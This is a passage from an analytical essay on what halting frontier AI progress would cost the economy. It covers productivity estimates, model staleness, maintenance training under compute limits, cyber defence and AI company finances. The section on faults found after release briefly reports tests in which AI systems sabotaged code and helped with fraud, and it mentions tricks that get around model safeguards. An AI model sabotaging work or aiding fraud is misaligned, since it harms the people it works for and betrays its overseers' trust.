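Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, assume much smaller time savings. Based on field trials and the experience of leading firms, they assume a task takes 26% to 36% less time with AI. That is a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 on the logarithmic scale economists use for these calculations, about a quarter of Anthropic's earlier figure.

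They estimate that AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, weighted by wages, and that people used it about 10% of the time they did those tasks. Labour earns 60% of US income, so at the lower saving the gain in TFP is:

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $75 billion a year, which is also a rough estimate of what frozen models could add.

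| Case | Tasks affected | How often people use AI for them | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.25–0.38% |
| Full adoption | 14% | 100% | 2.5–3.8% |
| Full adoption across more tasks | 30% | 100% | 5.4–8.1% |

On these inputs, people have gained only a tenth of what they could from AI on the tasks where they already use it. The second row is probably too high, because people tend to start with the cases where AI helps most, and the rest may benefit less. The third row is more speculative. Korinek and colleagues count only tasks for which people already use Claude a fair amount, so 14% is a cautious figure. The 30% comes from the middle of the range that researchers have rated as feasible for AI, and nobody has shown that today's models would save a quarter of the time on all of that work.

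Anthropic's lowest estimates, of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points added to annual labour productivity growth, correspond to a similar total TFP gain of roughly 4% to 5% over ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations depend on data about how people use Claude.

How many years of growth this would bring depends on the speed of adoption. Korinek and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of AI-assisted work to unassisted work grows by the same factor every year. In their slowest scenario, adoption rises from 10% in mid-2026 to 20% at the start of 2030. The ratio therefore rises from 1:9 to 1:4, or about 26% a year, and at that rate adoption would take 19 years to go from 10% to 90%. In their middle scenario, adoption reaches 40% by 2030, and the same increase to 90% would take under nine years.

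Raising adoption from 10% to 90% on the 14% of tasks would add 2% to 3% to TFP. Spread over nine to 19 years, that is 0.1 to 0.35 percentage points a year, in an economy where TFP normally grows by about 1% a year. Using AI on 30% of tasks would roughly double the gain. So the Semafor column is probably right that today's models could support years of extra growth, but the growth would be mild unless the models are much more useful than assumed here.

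The column's condition about data centres seems easier to meet. Computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If a halt didn't also restrict chips and that growth continued, capacity could support ten times as much use in about two and a half years, which is probably less time than firms would need to reorganise their work.

### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios for 2030, in which AI raises US GDP by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% above what it would otherwise have been. None of them assumes a halt in AI progress, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that they ignore political obstacles such as demands for a pause. The lowest scenario is the closest to a halt, because the time AI saves on each task never improves. The share of tasks affected rises to 20% and adoption doubles, but both could happen even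 if models stopped improving. The gain in this scenario would be worth about $540 billion a year by 2030. The other two scenarios assume better AI, so they can't show what today's models would yield.

Korinek and colleagues note that estimates by Acemoglu and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are close to their own lowest scenario, while 2023 forecasts by banks and consultants resemble the middle one. Outside economists who read a draft also disagreed about the lowest scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some thought it understated what the data already show.

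Scientific research may be the largest omission from estimates like Acemoglu's. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that he ignored the most important ways AI could affect the economy. It suggests that productivity growth could double if AI let more scientific fields advance through computing power. Korinek and colleagues included research and found a small effect. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical experiments still take time and the benefits of discoveries arrive over decades. They call this a likely lower bound. A halt could last long enough for some of those benefits to arrive, so the contribution of frozen models to research could eventually matter more than it does in a forecast for 2030.

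GDP also misses most of what people do with AI at home. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a medical letter or help a child with homework may value it highly, but the national accounts record at most the price of a subscription. Korinek and colleagues leave such uses out. If AI progress stopped, people would keep these benefits, and others could gain them without any firm having to reorganise.

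### Wide adoption, few measured results

Estimates of how many organisations use AI vary widely depending on the question asked. In US Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues, 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025. Ramp, a business payments company, found in August 2026 that 56.1% of the businesses it tracks were paying for AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). In a survey cited by The National, 88% of organisations had used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but in almost every part of the business, fewer than 10% of organisations used AI agents. In most of these figures, a firm counts as a user even if only one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for help.

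The share of working time spent using generative AI is more informative. It was 5.7% by August 2025, according to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis cited in The National. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for a year earlier was at most 3.5%, so use is growing quickly from a low level.

The 5.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the inputs of Korinek and colleagues, which imply that almost a year later people used AI for only 1.4% of the economy's tasks (10% of 14%). If 5.7% is closer to the truth, and AI saves as much time as they assume, it has already raised TFP by 1.0% to 1.5%. That would be about 40% of the gain available on the 14% of tasks, rather than 10%. Higher current use would mean that today's models have already brought larger benefits, but also that less remains to be gained from using them on the same tasks.

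Working hours show how much people use AI, but not what they produce with it. Researchers can measure this in software, where they can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched the AI tool use of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to their output. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But software releases rose by only 30%, according to an account of the study that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise at all.

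Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At an elasticity of zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and 0.25 is not far above that. As an illustration, suppose AI-assisted coding (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and matter equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives this output:

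Output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%, close to the 30% in the study. Even if A became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. In this example, a better coding model would add almost nothing unless it could also take over some of the human work. A firm that found a quicker way to review code could release more software with the model it already has.

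App marketplaces leave out the large amount of software that companies write for their own use. But the study is a reason not to judge the value of AI by how much code, text or analysis people produce with it.

### Unused potential or inadequate models

Such wide use may have produced such modest results because firms haven't learned to use the models they have. In that case, frozen models would become more valuable as firms caught up. Another possible explanation is that the models aren't good enough for most work, in which case much of their apparent potential would never be realized without further progress.

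Several people who sell or study business software prefer the first explanation. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says that most business customers don't use the newest models and wouldn't stop adopting AI for lack of newer ones. The National cites OpenAI's finding that the heaviest users apply AI to more kinds of task and report much larger gains than typical employees do. But OpenAI sells the product, and the heaviest users may simply have jobs that suit it.

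Spending data are more mixed. Nolan reports that Ramp's customers are moving towards cheaper models that are good enough for most of their work. The most expensive models processed 45% of these customers' text, down from a peak of 53% in August but higher than at the start of July. Customers presumably still pay for these models because cheaper ones can't do all of their work.

The evidence for the second explanation is at least as strong. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that AI companies have yet to build a product outside coding that makes most white-collar workers much more productive. In Appel and colleagues' data, business software that called Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Those models predate Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones are considerably better.

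Moderate error rates can make it impractical to reorganise work around AI, because errors accumulate. If a process has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, only about 60% of cases are error-free. At 99% per step, about 90% are. A firm with the less reliable model has to keep someone checking every case, which may use up most of the saving.

The National's column also cites a trial by METR, a research group, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The column takes this as a sign that the bottleneck is increasingly organisational. The trial better supports the opposite reading, because the tools slowed the programmers down even though they knew their projects very well and didn't have to wait for a company to redesign anything.

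Each explanation probably fits a different kind of work. Many firms could use existing models much more than they do for short tasks that are easy to check, such as fixing a software fault that an automatic test will catch. Long tasks in which mistakes are serious and hard to spot need more reliable models or better ways to check their work. The "backlog" is therefore real, but it covers much less of the economy than the tasks AI can sometimes do.

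### Getting more from the same model

A frozen model can still become more reliable, even on harder tasks. Scaffolding, the software around the model, can have it write a plan, test its work, read the error messages and try again. If a model solves a programming task 45% of the time and a reliable test can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.55³, or 83%. That assumes the attempts fail independently, which is optimistic because a model often repeats the same mistake. The method also works much less well for tasks such as legal advice, where no quick test can identify the right answer.

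Appel and colleagues found that when software sent Claude a task in a single message, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, where people could break up a task and correct Claude along the way, the success rate fell more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours. The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and people may have used chat for tasks that suited it. But the comparison suggests that the same models can handle much longer tasks when somebody guides them, and scaffolding might supply some of that guidance automatically.

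Developers can also give a model better instructions, let it reason for longer or retrain it for a particular job. In 2026 researchers seldom find out how much all these methods could achieve together, because frontier models go out of date too quickly. A team that spent two years getting the most out of one model would finish long after its customers had moved on, and could usually have gained more by switching to a newer one.

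Thousands of researchers spent years working with ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018, and adapted them to many tasks. No recent frontier model has had comparable study, so nobody can put a firm upper limit on what today's models could do. If AI progress halted, engineers who now build new models could study and adapt existing ones instead. Chip designers made a similar change in the 2000s, when they could no longer make processors much faster by raising their clock speed and began putting several processors on one chip.

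If better methods doubled the time saved on each task, from 26% to about 52%, full adoption on the same 14% of tasks would raise TFP by about 6% instead of 2.5%. Nobody has shown that scaffolding alone could achieve this. Some halts would also forbid part of the work on better methods. The AI Futures Project's pause, read literally, would forbid retraining, while the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would allow small amounts. Governments would have to consider that a model with hidden useful abilities may also have hidden dangerous ones.

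Lower running costs would also help by making AI worth using for more tasks. Ramp's customers paid $0.68 per million tokens in August 2026, 41% less than in March. The price fell partly because they chose cheaper models, but engineers could keep making existing models more efficient during most kinds of halt.

### The delayed payoff of electric factories

Electrification is the usual example of a technology whose benefits came long after its invention. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work hardly changed.

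The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft, build lighter factories on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This redesign accounts for the nearly 40-year delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot but still passes every claim through the same six departments is at the first stage, and would have to redesign how it handles claims to reach the second.

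The precedent supports the idea that firms can keep gaining from a technology for decades as they reorganise, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so if the technology stopped improving. Motors, generators and power networks improved during those 40 years, and electricity got much cheaper. If motors had not improved after 1890, some of the later factories might not have been worth building. An electric motor also did its job reliably once installed, whereas a model may fail at the step a firm has redesigned its work around. And people remember electricity because it succeeded. They are less likely to cite technologies that firms adopted with high hopes and later dropped.

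Reorganising around AI could take much less than 40 years, because an insurer, for example, can change its software without a new building. Appel and colleagues estimate that use of Claude per person could even out across US states within two to five years, while earlier technologies took about half a century to spread fully. They base this on only three months of data and warn that the true pace could be much slower. Using Claude is also a much smaller change than redesigning a company.

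A halt might speed up the redesign. A manager who expects a much better model within months has good reason to wait, because she might have to redo the work. If she knew the model would stay the same for ten years, she would gain nothing by waiting and could spread the cost over that time. A halt would not help firms whose plans depend on a more reliable model.

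## Which current benefits would fade without new models

A firm that spends years redesigning its work around a frozen model needs the model to stay useful for years. The model's weights stay the same while laws and medical guidelines change, programmers rewrite the software it works with, and criminals learn its weaknesses. Funding for the service could also run short.

A frozen model loses value only if it does a job worse than it used to or if the job gets harder, so falling in the rankings, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, doesn't count as a loss.

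### Knowledge that goes out of date

*TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events. Most of the models were trained on text ending in 2023. They did about equally well on events from across 2015 to 2022, but notably worse on events from 2023 to 2025. Most also refused more often to answer questions about the later period. A refusal does little harm, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

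A model's medical knowledge goes out of date less visibly. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models could identify the current version of a medical guideline. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoff. This is likely because doctors have written about older guidelines for years, while the training text contains little about recent ones. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, cites research that explains outdated medical answers in the same way.

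Even a new model is partly out of date, so hospitals and law firms already need to give it current documents. A halt in new models would therefore change less for them than it first appears.

Models go stale faster on some subjects than on others. Research cited in *TiC-LM* (2025) found strong decay for news, social media and science but less for food reviews, and *YourBench* (2025) cites a drop in accuracy of more than 20% on terms coined long after a model's training. The measured decay also depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decay in eight frontier models over 26 months when a language model wrote the questions from scientific papers, but clear decay when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Any single figure for how fast models go stale may therefore be unreliable.

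Search tools deal with most of the problem of a model's knowledge going out of date. A model that can read a guideline today will be able to read one published in 2030. It might need further training if a field changed so much that new documents relied on ideas absent from its training data. For most office work, a change that large would probably take many years.

### Software that changes

Programmers use libraries of ready-made code, whose commands change from one version to the next. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Between 33% and 71% of each library's commands changed, appeared or disappeared over those versions. The models did equally well across versions on commands that stayed the same. They did worse on the other commands as versions got newer, and even the strongest models scored 7 to 10 points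 lower on these than on the stable commands. Larger models in one family did better overall, but their scores fell at the same rate as those of the smaller models.

Telling a model which version to use made no measurable difference. Giving it the right documentation raised its accuracy by 10 to 20 points, enough to close the whole gap. But a model looks something up only when it detects that it lacks information, and an outdated command often still runs, so nothing triggers a lookup. The scaffolding therefore has to supply the documentation automatically, for example by reading the version number from the project's files and inserting the relevant pages every time.

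The models in this test had no tools and no time to reason, so a coding agent that tests its own code would catch some of these mistakes. A firm can also keep using the old version of a library, as many large projects do, until that version stops getting security fixes. If most of the world's code came from a few frozen models, library maintainers would also have a good reason to stop changing commands.

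### Faults discovered after release

A new model usually fixes some of its predecessor's faults and brings new ones. A frozen model keeps its faults until somebody fixes them, and tricks for getting around its safeguards keep working. Scher and colleagues point out that such tricks are relatively easy to find. Anthropic's research also found AI systems sabotaging code and helping with fraud in controlled tests, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

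Developers can often contain a fault without changing the weights, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Claude Fable 5, and users can pass the cases a model handles badly to a person. Keeping the same model for years may even help, because engineers who had worked with it for five years would know its weaknesses much better than anyone knows those of a model released last month.

Fraud is harder to contain because criminals adapt. If a bank never updates its fraud detector, criminals can keep trying small variations until one gets through, then reuse it. If the detector's weights are public, they can test variations on their own computers. The bank can add rules for each trick it discovers, but it will eventually want to retrain the detector on recent cases.

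### Whether a halt would allow maintenance training

Maintenance training uses the same computation as any other training, so an inspector can't tell from the computation whether the developer is updating a model or trying to make it more capable. The developer may not be able to separate the two either. A model that learns a library's new commands becomes a better programmer. Training it to stop making a certain reasoning error in medical cases may improve its reasoning about everything else, and a halt is supposed to prevent that kind of improvement.

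Inspectors could test the model before and after an update, but general tests are imprecise. The margin of error on Epoch AI's index can be almost as large as a year of progress at the frontier, so inspectors could miss a gain of several points. They would therefore need to compare each version with the original frozen model as well as the previous version, so that small gains couldn't add up unnoticed.

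Limits on compute are easier to check. Scher and colleagues would treat further training of an existing model as a separate run, count only the new computation, and ban runs above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Giving a model better instructions would not count as training, so developers could keep improving scaffolding.

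At six operations per weight per token, these limits would allow the following amounts of new text in each run.

| Weights the model uses per token | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 17 billion tokens | 167 billion tokens |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 billion tokens | 17 billion tokens |

At 1,000 tokens per article, 17 billion tokens is 17 million articles. That should be enough to cover a year's important laws, medical guidelines and software manuals, even for a very large model. Cost would hardly matter, since a thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could finish a 10²³ FLOP run in about three days.

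Other kinds of maintenance might not fit within the compute limit. A model can forget old material as it learns new material, so developers have to repeat some of the old, which uses part of the allowed compute. Correcting behaviour with graded tasks takes more compute per lesson than training on text, because the model has to attempt each task. The limit is only about 0.15% of the compute estimated for GPT-5. A rule that let developers use 1% of a model's original training compute each year would give GPT-5 more than six times as much. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to maintain a frontier model for ten years.

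Among the other halt proposals, the AI Futures Project's temporary pause (read literally) and chips with built-in weights would rule out maintenance training. Minimum compute shares would leave plenty of compute for it, because even 5% of a large company's chips could do far more than a 10²³ FLOP training run. Under most of the proposals, then, developers could keep a model's knowledge current, but they might have to wait for an inspector before making urgent repairs. Governments could avoid that delay by approving small repairs to medical and other critical systems in advance.

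### Cyber defence

A model that finds security flaws becomes less useful to defenders if attackers get a better one. Attackers will then find flaws that the defenders' model misses, even if that model has a search tool or gets a small update. While AI development continues, defenders therefore need new models about as fast as attackers get them. Restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos give approved defenders a head start, but open-weight models soon catch up.

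A halt that binds everyone stops the attackers' models from improving too. Suppose a hospital's new software adds 20 flaws a month that the best current model can find. Attackers have that model, and the hospital's staff use it to fix half of the outstanding flaws each month. The number left at the end of each month settles at 20. Now a better model comes out that can find another 400. The staff need about four months to get the number down to 45. If such a model came out every two months, the number would settle into a cycle that never went below about 150. With no new models, the staff would catch up. (All these figures are invented.)

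A halt would also preserve the defenders' lead. Attackers who rely on open-weight models would stay months behind the best closed models for as long as the halt lasted, unless they stole those models' weights or bypassed their safeguards.

Hospitals don't always fix flaws promptly, though, and an attacker may need only one. Attackers can also improve their scaffolding. The greatest danger is that a government or criminal group secretly trains a better model while everyone else obeys the halt, in which case the halt would have made defence harder. Scher and colleagues admit that attackers might be ahead for a while, even if defenders could eventually secure all critical systems. They therefore argue for halting before such models exist. Their argument is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies, although a halt would still give defenders time to use existing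 models.

An exemption for defensive models would be hard to write, because a model that can find security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a thief. The exemptions that Scher and colleagues propose for safe, specialised AI would hardly cover such a model. It would be safer to give supervised defenders more computing power so they can run the best existing model for longer.

Two scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* illustrate how well existing AI defences work could depend on what attackers can do. In one, AI progress stalls and cybercrime rises, but AI-based defences protect large firms and essential services. In the other, progress resumes, hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and smaller firms have to buy stronger defensive models to survive. The scenarios are fictional, so they aren't evidence of how likely either outcome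 is.

### Whether running models pays for itself

If companies sold today's models at a loss, a halt in AI progress could end the service as soon as investors lost interest. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to prepare for selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives the main figures for the first half of 2026.

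| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $2.4 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.6 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.9 billion |

After paying the costs of serving its customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. It still made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Without spending on training, research and internal use, it would have made a profit of roughly $5 billion.

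OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports that by October the company kept about 70% of what paying users spent after the cost of running models for them. But most ChatGPT users don't pay. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that the margin was only about 30% with free users included, and that salaries and marketing used all of it. OpenAI could barely have kept running its models without outside money, and it had nothing left for research.

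Sevilla and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI's products earned about $2 billion, after computing costs, during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. The company had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before that. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value quickly, because a better model soon replaces each one. A halt would slow that loss. At the same rate of earnings, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, not counting salaries and marketing.

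### How much spending assumes better models

Companies have ordered computing power for a much larger business than they have today. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity and equipment, and says Anthropic can't cancel 70% of this. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, give a total of up to $807 billion, including some deals that can still be cancelled. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone would cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything.

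In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Revenue would need to grow by more than half to pay for those five deals, and Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that weaker demand would put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins. Amodei has said that a company could go bankrupt if it expects revenue to grow tenfold a year and gets only fivefold growth.

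Some of the growth could come from wider use of existing models. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it. But the models improved a great deal over that year, so nobody can tell how much of the increase would have happened without the improvements.

Anthropic's plans depend heavily on progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers finding its models less impressive than competitors'. This gives one company a reason not to stop alone. If every company stopped, no rival could pull ahead, although they would probably have to compete harder on price.

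Investors expect even more growth. Some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, according to the Arizona Daily Star. That is about 22 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sacra, an investor-research site. Investors would be unlikely to provide all of that money without the prospect of better models.

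### What falling investment would do to users

If Anthropic's valuation fell by $1 trillion tomorrow, its shareholders would be poorer, but Claude would answer as many questions as before. The valuation depends on the future profits shareholders expect, while users care about what the service does for them, what it costs and whether it keeps running.

A service can survive even when the people who built it lose most of their money. Imagine a data centre that cost $10 billion to build, takes in $1.5 billion a year and costs $0.5 billion a year to run. If its revenue halves, it earns only $0.25 billion a year after running costs, a 2.5% return on the original $10 billion. The owner would still lose that $0.25 billion a year by closing it. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer who pays $2.5 billion for the data centre can earn 10% a year by keeping it open. But when the chips eventually need replacing,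 prices will have to be high enough to pay for new ones.

Some users would suffer, and free services would be the most vulnerable. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on free users in 2025. The company might limit free use or show more advertisements. Customers of a company that closed would have to switch suppliers, and those without a fallback could lose weeks of work. Anthropic has more time to adjust than most AI companies because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

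The financial damage could also spread. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. One such deal raised $35 billion, and another worth $63 billion followed in October. If the companies renting the chips stopped paying, lenders could lose a lot, and a credit crisis would hurt people who had never used AI. Governments would have to weigh that harm when considering a sudden halt, and could reduce it by announcing the limits well in advance.

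### Whether prices would keep falling

Some recent price cuts came with new models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency. A halt would end price cuts that depend on training a better model. Developers could still look for faster ways to run existing models and reuse computation when many customers send similar text. They could also train a small model to copy a large one (distillation), as long as the training stayed within the halt's limits.

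A halt could lower prices more quickly by freeing chips to serve customers. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If the company used the rest for customers too, it could serve nearly four times as much. The company says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve, which helps keep its prices high. It would also have to pay for much of its capacity even if that capacity went unused, so it would be better off selling it cheaply than leaving it idle.

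Anthropic has plenty of room to cut prices, because serving costs are only about 15% of its revenue. If competition pushed prices down to twice those costs, customers would pay 70% less. At that price, the company might not be able to pay its suppliers everything it has promised. If suppliers went bankrupt and stopped building, or governments restricted chip production, growing demand could eventually push prices back up. Cheaper chips would help keep prices down in the long run, but only if somebody still had a reason to develop them.

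### Adoption against decay

Society can get more value from a frozen model even as the model becomes less useful, if enough people start using it. Suppose people now get 20% of the value that a model could provide if everyone used it well, and that this share rises to 60% over five years. If the model's potential value falls by 5% each year, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of it remains after five years. The value people actually get would still more than double, from 20% of the original potential to 0.60 × 77% = 46%.

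| Yearly loss of value | Value people get after five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.14 |

The break-even rate is a loss of about 20% a year, because adoption triples over five years and 0.80⁵ is about a third. Slower adoption lowers the break-even rate. At the pace of Korinek and colleagues' slowest scenario, use would rise from 20% to only 44% in five years, and the break-even rate would be about 15%.

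Adoption can't rise forever, so it can't offset the model's decay indefinitely. If use stayed at 60% after the fifth year and the model kept losing 5% of its value a year, the benefit would fall back to 0.20 about 21 years after the halt began. Preserving the gains through a halt of that length would require regular maintenance or much wider use.

The studies of outdated knowledge measure accuracy on tests, which is weak evidence of how much value a model loses each year. That loss differs between uses. Suppose 70% of a model's value declines by 2% a year, 20% by 10%, and 10% by 40%. The total falls by 7.4% in the first year, but the average over five years is only about 5.4% a year, because the uses that fade fastest soon have little value left to lose. With these invented figures, the value people get would still rise to about 0.46. A yearly loss above 15% or 20% seems unlikely for office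 work as a whole if people can use search tools and maintenance training, but it is quite possible for security and fraud detection.

The table below sorts some common uses of AI by what they would need to stay useful. "Durable" uses would last for years with the model as it is, and "maintainable" uses would need search tools, better scaffolding or small amounts of training. The last group would need a more capable model.

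| Use | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising or rewriting a text the user supplies | Durable | The user provides the facts, and language changes slowly |
| Tutoring in school mathematics | Durable | The subject hardly changes |
| Looking after software whose libraries stay the same | Durable | The commands the model knows still work |
| Writing code with current libraries | Maintainable | Scaffolding can supply the latest documentation |
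| Answering medical and legal questions | Maintainable | Search can find current guidelines and laws |
| Detecting fraud | Maintainable | Banks can retrain on recent cases, if the halt allows it |
| Finding security flaws when attackers' models are frozen too | Maintainable | Defenders can catch up with the flaws that existing models find |
| Finding security flaws when attackers have better models | Dependent on new models | Defenders can't see the flaws that attackers find |
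| Writing code nobody understands, for a later model to clean up | Dependent on new models | The later model never arrives |
| Running long projects without supervision | Dependent on new models, in most fields | Today's models still make too many errors, so this is mostly a hoped-for benefit |

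## What a halt would give up, and when that price is worth paying

A halt could preserve most of today's benefits and still give up most of what AI might eventually provide. An office could keep summarising reports with its current model, but a patient whose disease no current model can help cure would lose a chance of recovery, and nobody knows how large that chance is. A halt is worth that loss only if better models are dangerous enough and waiting would make them safer.

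### What better models might add

Korinek and colleagues' 2030 scenarios give a rough idea of how much growth a halt would give up. If better models would have produced the middle scenario (8.3% more GDP) instead of the lowest (1.6%), a halt would cost about 6.7% of GDP in 2030, or $2 trillion. If they would have produced the extreme scenario, it would cost about 31%. The scenarios assume better models, so they aren't evidence that such models will arrive.

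Expectations for science vary even more. Haggstrom reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei has written of compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI-assisted research adds very little by 2030. The two views are compatible if most of the gains come after 2030, in which case a halt would give up little at first and much more later.

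Opponents of a pause often point to medicine. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a 2023 reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause, listed earlier detection of strokes and cancer and new treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Some of this doesn't need a frontier model. A system that marks growths during a colonoscopy is specialised AI, which Scher and colleagues would exempt from their halt. New treatments are a stronger argument against a halt, but they also depend on clinical trials. If drug companies already have more promising compounds than they can test, a model that proposes more will save few lives until trials get faster.

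### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out when faster growth would justify a risk to everyone's life. He imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. US policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore carries an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so in this example it is worth continuing.

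As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and a year of life is worth more by comparison. They should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year, because the expected loss from extinction then equals the gain from growth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), they should run the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one in three chance of extinction. With moderately higher risk aversion (a coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

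At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, and they shouldn't start at all. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.7%. Jones says that both risk figures, 1% and 2%, are made up, so two people who disagree only about which is right could reach opposite conclusions about a halt.

Medical progress greatly strengthens the case for continuing AI development. Rich people gain little from more money but still gain a lot from more years of life. Jones finds that even cautious people could accept a large risk of extinction from AI if it sharply reduced deaths from other causes.

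Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Stanford GSB (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year and reports that spending over 20% of GDP is justified in some of his cases. For comparison, Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

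The same prices give a rough test of whether a halt is worthwhile. A loss of output that builds up steadily to 6.7% of GDP over four years would come to about $12,000 per American. That is worth paying if the halt lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by at least 0.12 percentage points. If output then stayed 6.7% lower for another 20 years, the halt would have to lower that chance by about 1.3 percentage points. Counting only lost income, and not any lives that better AI would have saved, a fairly small improvement in safety would justify a halt.

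### The people who would die waiting

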